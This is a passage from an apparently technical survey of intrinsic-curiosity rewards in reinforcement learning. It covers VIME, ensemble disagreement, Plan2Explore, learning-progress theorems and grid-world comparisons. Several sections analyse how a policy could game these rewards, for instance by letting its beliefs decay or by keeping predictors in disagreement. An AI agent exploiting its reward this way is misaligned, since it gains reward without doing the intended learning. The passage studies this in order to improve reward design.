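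1. The agent acts, and the system stores what happened in a pool that discards its oldest transitions first.
2. For each transition, the system calculates how far one training step on that transition alone would shift the curves, measured by KL divergence.
3. It divides this gain by a typical gain from earlier runs.
4. It adds the result, multiplied by η, to the outside reward.
5. The world model trains on random samples from the pool, and the policy learns from the rewards.

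The method is partly protected against noise because the gain depends on the width of the curves as well as the latest error. A large error therefore brings little reward once the weights are nearly certain.

These steps, however, remove the cap on the total. The curves stay fixed while the system scores a round, so if the robot opens the cupboard 20 times before the model trains, it earns the same gain 20 times. Step 3 also removes the limit over longer periods. If every gain halved from one round to the next, so would the typical gain, and the reward would stay the same. Houthooft and colleagues argue that the division is harmless because differences between gains vanish once the model has learned everything. But dividing by a shrinking number enlarges those differences.

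A policy could also let the curves widen. Training pulls them towards their initial widths, and only the transitions in the pool counteract this. Once the garage's transitions have dropped out of the pool, the model can become uncertain about the garage again, and the agent can go back and earn reward for relearning it. How soon this happens depends on the size of the pool and on how much the garage resembles places the agent still visits.

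It is unknown whether any agent has learned to do this. Houthooft and colleagues judged their agents by external reward, such as reward for getting a car out of a valley, so an agent that let its beliefs decay between visits could still have done well. The quality of the approximation affects exploration. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced VIME's world model with one that used a different approximation to the Bayesian posterior, and agents explored considerably more efficiently on all three tasks.

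Houthooft and colleagues also derived a link to Schmidhuber's compression reward. If the curves matched the true posterior exactly, compression progress would equal the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction. The two rewards performed about equally well in their experiments. Reversing the direction would not help with the coin, because heads would then earn 0.74 bits and tails 0.53, the same total of 1.27 bits per pair.

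### Disagreement among several predictors

An approximation that takes less computation follows from an identity in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017). The expected information gain equals the average divergence between each hypothesis's prediction and the agent's overall prediction, weighted by the hypothesis's probability. The agent can therefore learn from an observation only if its hypotheses make different predictions about it.

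Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, let five neural networks stand in for the hypotheses. The networks start with different weights, and each trains on its own random sample of the data. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

r_t = average over k of ‖ f_k(s_t, a_t) − f̄(s_t, a_t) ‖²

where f_k is the prediction of network k and f̄ is the mean prediction. Faced with noise, all five networks should eventually predict the average outcome, so they agree and the reward fades. In the test with handwritten digits that Hou and colleagues later reused, the disagreement fell almost to zero for predictable and random successors alike, while a prediction-error reward stayed high for the random ones. In a maze with a television that the agent could switch, agents rewarded for disagreement did better than agents rewarded for error. Without the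 television, the two did about equally well.

The reward does not depend on what the agent observes after acting, so the system can calculate directly how changing the action would change the disagreement. Pathak and colleagues used this calculation in 2019 to train a real robot arm. The arm touched unfamiliar objects in about 67 per cent of its actions, compared with 17 per cent for a random policy and 1 per cent for a policy trained on prediction error with ordinary reinforcement learning.

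This reward depends on how much the networks currently disagree, whether or not the disagreement later shrinks. That makes no difference for an ideal Bayesian agent, because the observation removes, on average, exactly the uncertainty that earned the reward. But neural networks may learn slowly or not at all, and the agent then keeps earning reward for the same disagreement, just as it did for the same error when the reward was raw prediction error.

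A policy can keep very simple predictors disagreeing forever. Suppose two copies of the one-weight predictor, whose correct weight is +1 in situation A and −1 in situation B, each train on a visit independently with probability one half. The copies disagree whenever they last trained in different situations, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step on which they disagree. An agent that alternates between A and B averages 4/9 per step. Choosing between A and B at random would earn 1/3 per step, and staying in A would soon earn nothing. It would be harder to keep networks disagreeing if they could tell A from B.

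*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) introduced Plan2Explore, which uses disagreement in planning. As Zarifis and colleagues summarise it, the system trains its exploration policy inside a learned world model and estimates disagreement with an ensemble of one-step predictors. The policy can therefore seek out places where it expects disagreement without having visited them first. Imagined steps add no data, so the predictors do not change during a plan. This gives much the same protection as the fixed scorer described earlier, and likewise does not cover unplanned harm.

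The evidence on noise is more complete than the evidence on manipulation. The 2019 tests measured game scores, success in the maze and contact with objects, and none of these measures would reveal a policy that kept its predictors in disagreement. Resistance to noise is also only partial over the length of a normal experiment, since the ensemble lost coverage in the noisy MountainCar test.

### Does learning progress track information gain?

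Hou and colleagues offer a theorem connecting the two families of reward. Learning Progress Monitoring rewards the agent for the fall in the logarithm of its model's error. They call this reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which should mean that a larger information gain always comes with a larger reward.

The theorem compares two quantities. One is the information gain, IG, that a dataset D provides about the weights. The other is an idealised reward, r, which is the average log error of models drawn from the old beliefs minus the log error of a model fitted to D. The theorem assumes that the log-likelihood of the data is a constant minus c times the log error, and concludes that

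r ≥ IG / c

and that r is zero exactly when IG is zero, provided that different errors always mean different likelihoods. The proof has two steps. The fitted model explains the data at least as well as the average model under the new beliefs. And by Jensen's inequality, the average log-likelihood under the old beliefs is no greater than the logarithm of the average likelihood. Together these give the bound.

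A lower bound does not make r monotone in information gain, so an agent can still receive a larger reward for learning less. Suppose there are two hypotheses and c is 1. If the agent considers them equally likely and the data favour one by 9 to 1, the information gain is 0.53 bits and the reward is 1.58. If the agent already gives the right hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and the data favour it by a million to one, the information gain is only 0.15 bits, but the reward is 1.99.

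The theorem does imply that a small reward means a small information gain, so a designer need not worry that an agent will learn a lot for little idealised reward. The danger with a curious agent is that it will earn a large reward for learning little, and the theorem cannot rule this out because it gives only a lower bound on the reward. With two equally likely hypotheses, the information gain can never exceed 1 bit, but r grows without limit as the evidence becomes more one-sided.

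According to the theorem, the idealised reward r is never negative, but the reward the algorithm computes is often negative because the current model is scored on an observation it has not yet trained on.

A second theorem is meant to show that the algorithm must use an average error for the old model, because a single old model could give a negative reward even when there is information to gain. The proof requires an old model that explains the data better than the fitted one. Hou and colleagues say that in practice they fit the model by exact or approximate maximum likelihood. By definition, no model explains the data better than the exact maximum-likelihood one, so the proof applies only when the fit falls short of maximum likelihood.

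### Novelty, information gain and control compared

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared three rewards in grid worlds. An agent gets a novelty reward for reaching rarely visited states, an information gain reward for changes in its beliefs, and an empowerment reward for reaching states where its actions have a large and reliable influence on what happens next. The main world contained lava, which ended the episode, and ice, where the agent slid at random.

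One agent was tabular, meaning it kept a count of every transition it had seen. Its information gain was the expected KL divergence between its predictions after and before one more observation. Over 10,000 steps this agent discovered the most states, but it often slid into lava while trying to predict the ice. The agent that sought only empowerment avoided death by staying where it started. An agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment had a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

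Mantiuk and colleagues regard the interest in ice as a failure to recognise randomness. Some of that interest is legitimate, because an agent can learn the odds of sliding each way. As with the coin of unknown bias, the information gained keeps shrinking but never quite reaches zero. The deaths in lava need not contradict the proof that an ideal knowledge-seeking agent avoids traps, because lava ended only the episode and the agent could resume learning in the next one.

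The other agent used DreamerV3, a system that learns its own compact description of the world from pixels. Mantiuk and colleagues trained it with intrinsic rewards alone and then tested it on new layouts with an outside reward. Novelty and information gain worked best in deterministic worlds, and empowerment worked best in random ones. Combinations of information gain and empowerment generally did at least as well as either alone. In a harmless world where walls moved at random, the agent rewarded for information gain fixated on the walls and seldom reached the goal during training.

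We can learn little from this result about information gain as Sun and colleagues define it. The Dreamer agent's reward was the KL divergence between the state it inferred after seeing an image and the state it had predicted beforehand. Those are beliefs about the agent's current surroundings, and they can change at every step even if the agent has nothing left to learn about how the world works. For example, an accurate world model of a fair coin gives heads and tails equal probability. Each time the coin lands, the inferred state becomes certain and the agent receives 1 bit of reward. So despite its name, this reward draws the agent to noise, just as prediction error does.

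Measuring surprise in a learned state may still reduce that weakness, since the state can leave out irrelevant detail. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (Li, 2026) reports that in a 2024 study by Tinker, Doya and Tani, curiosity about hidden states resisted noisy observations better than prediction-error curiosity did. But if the learned state must track the walls to predict the agent's path, it cannot leave them out, and they will keep producing surprise.
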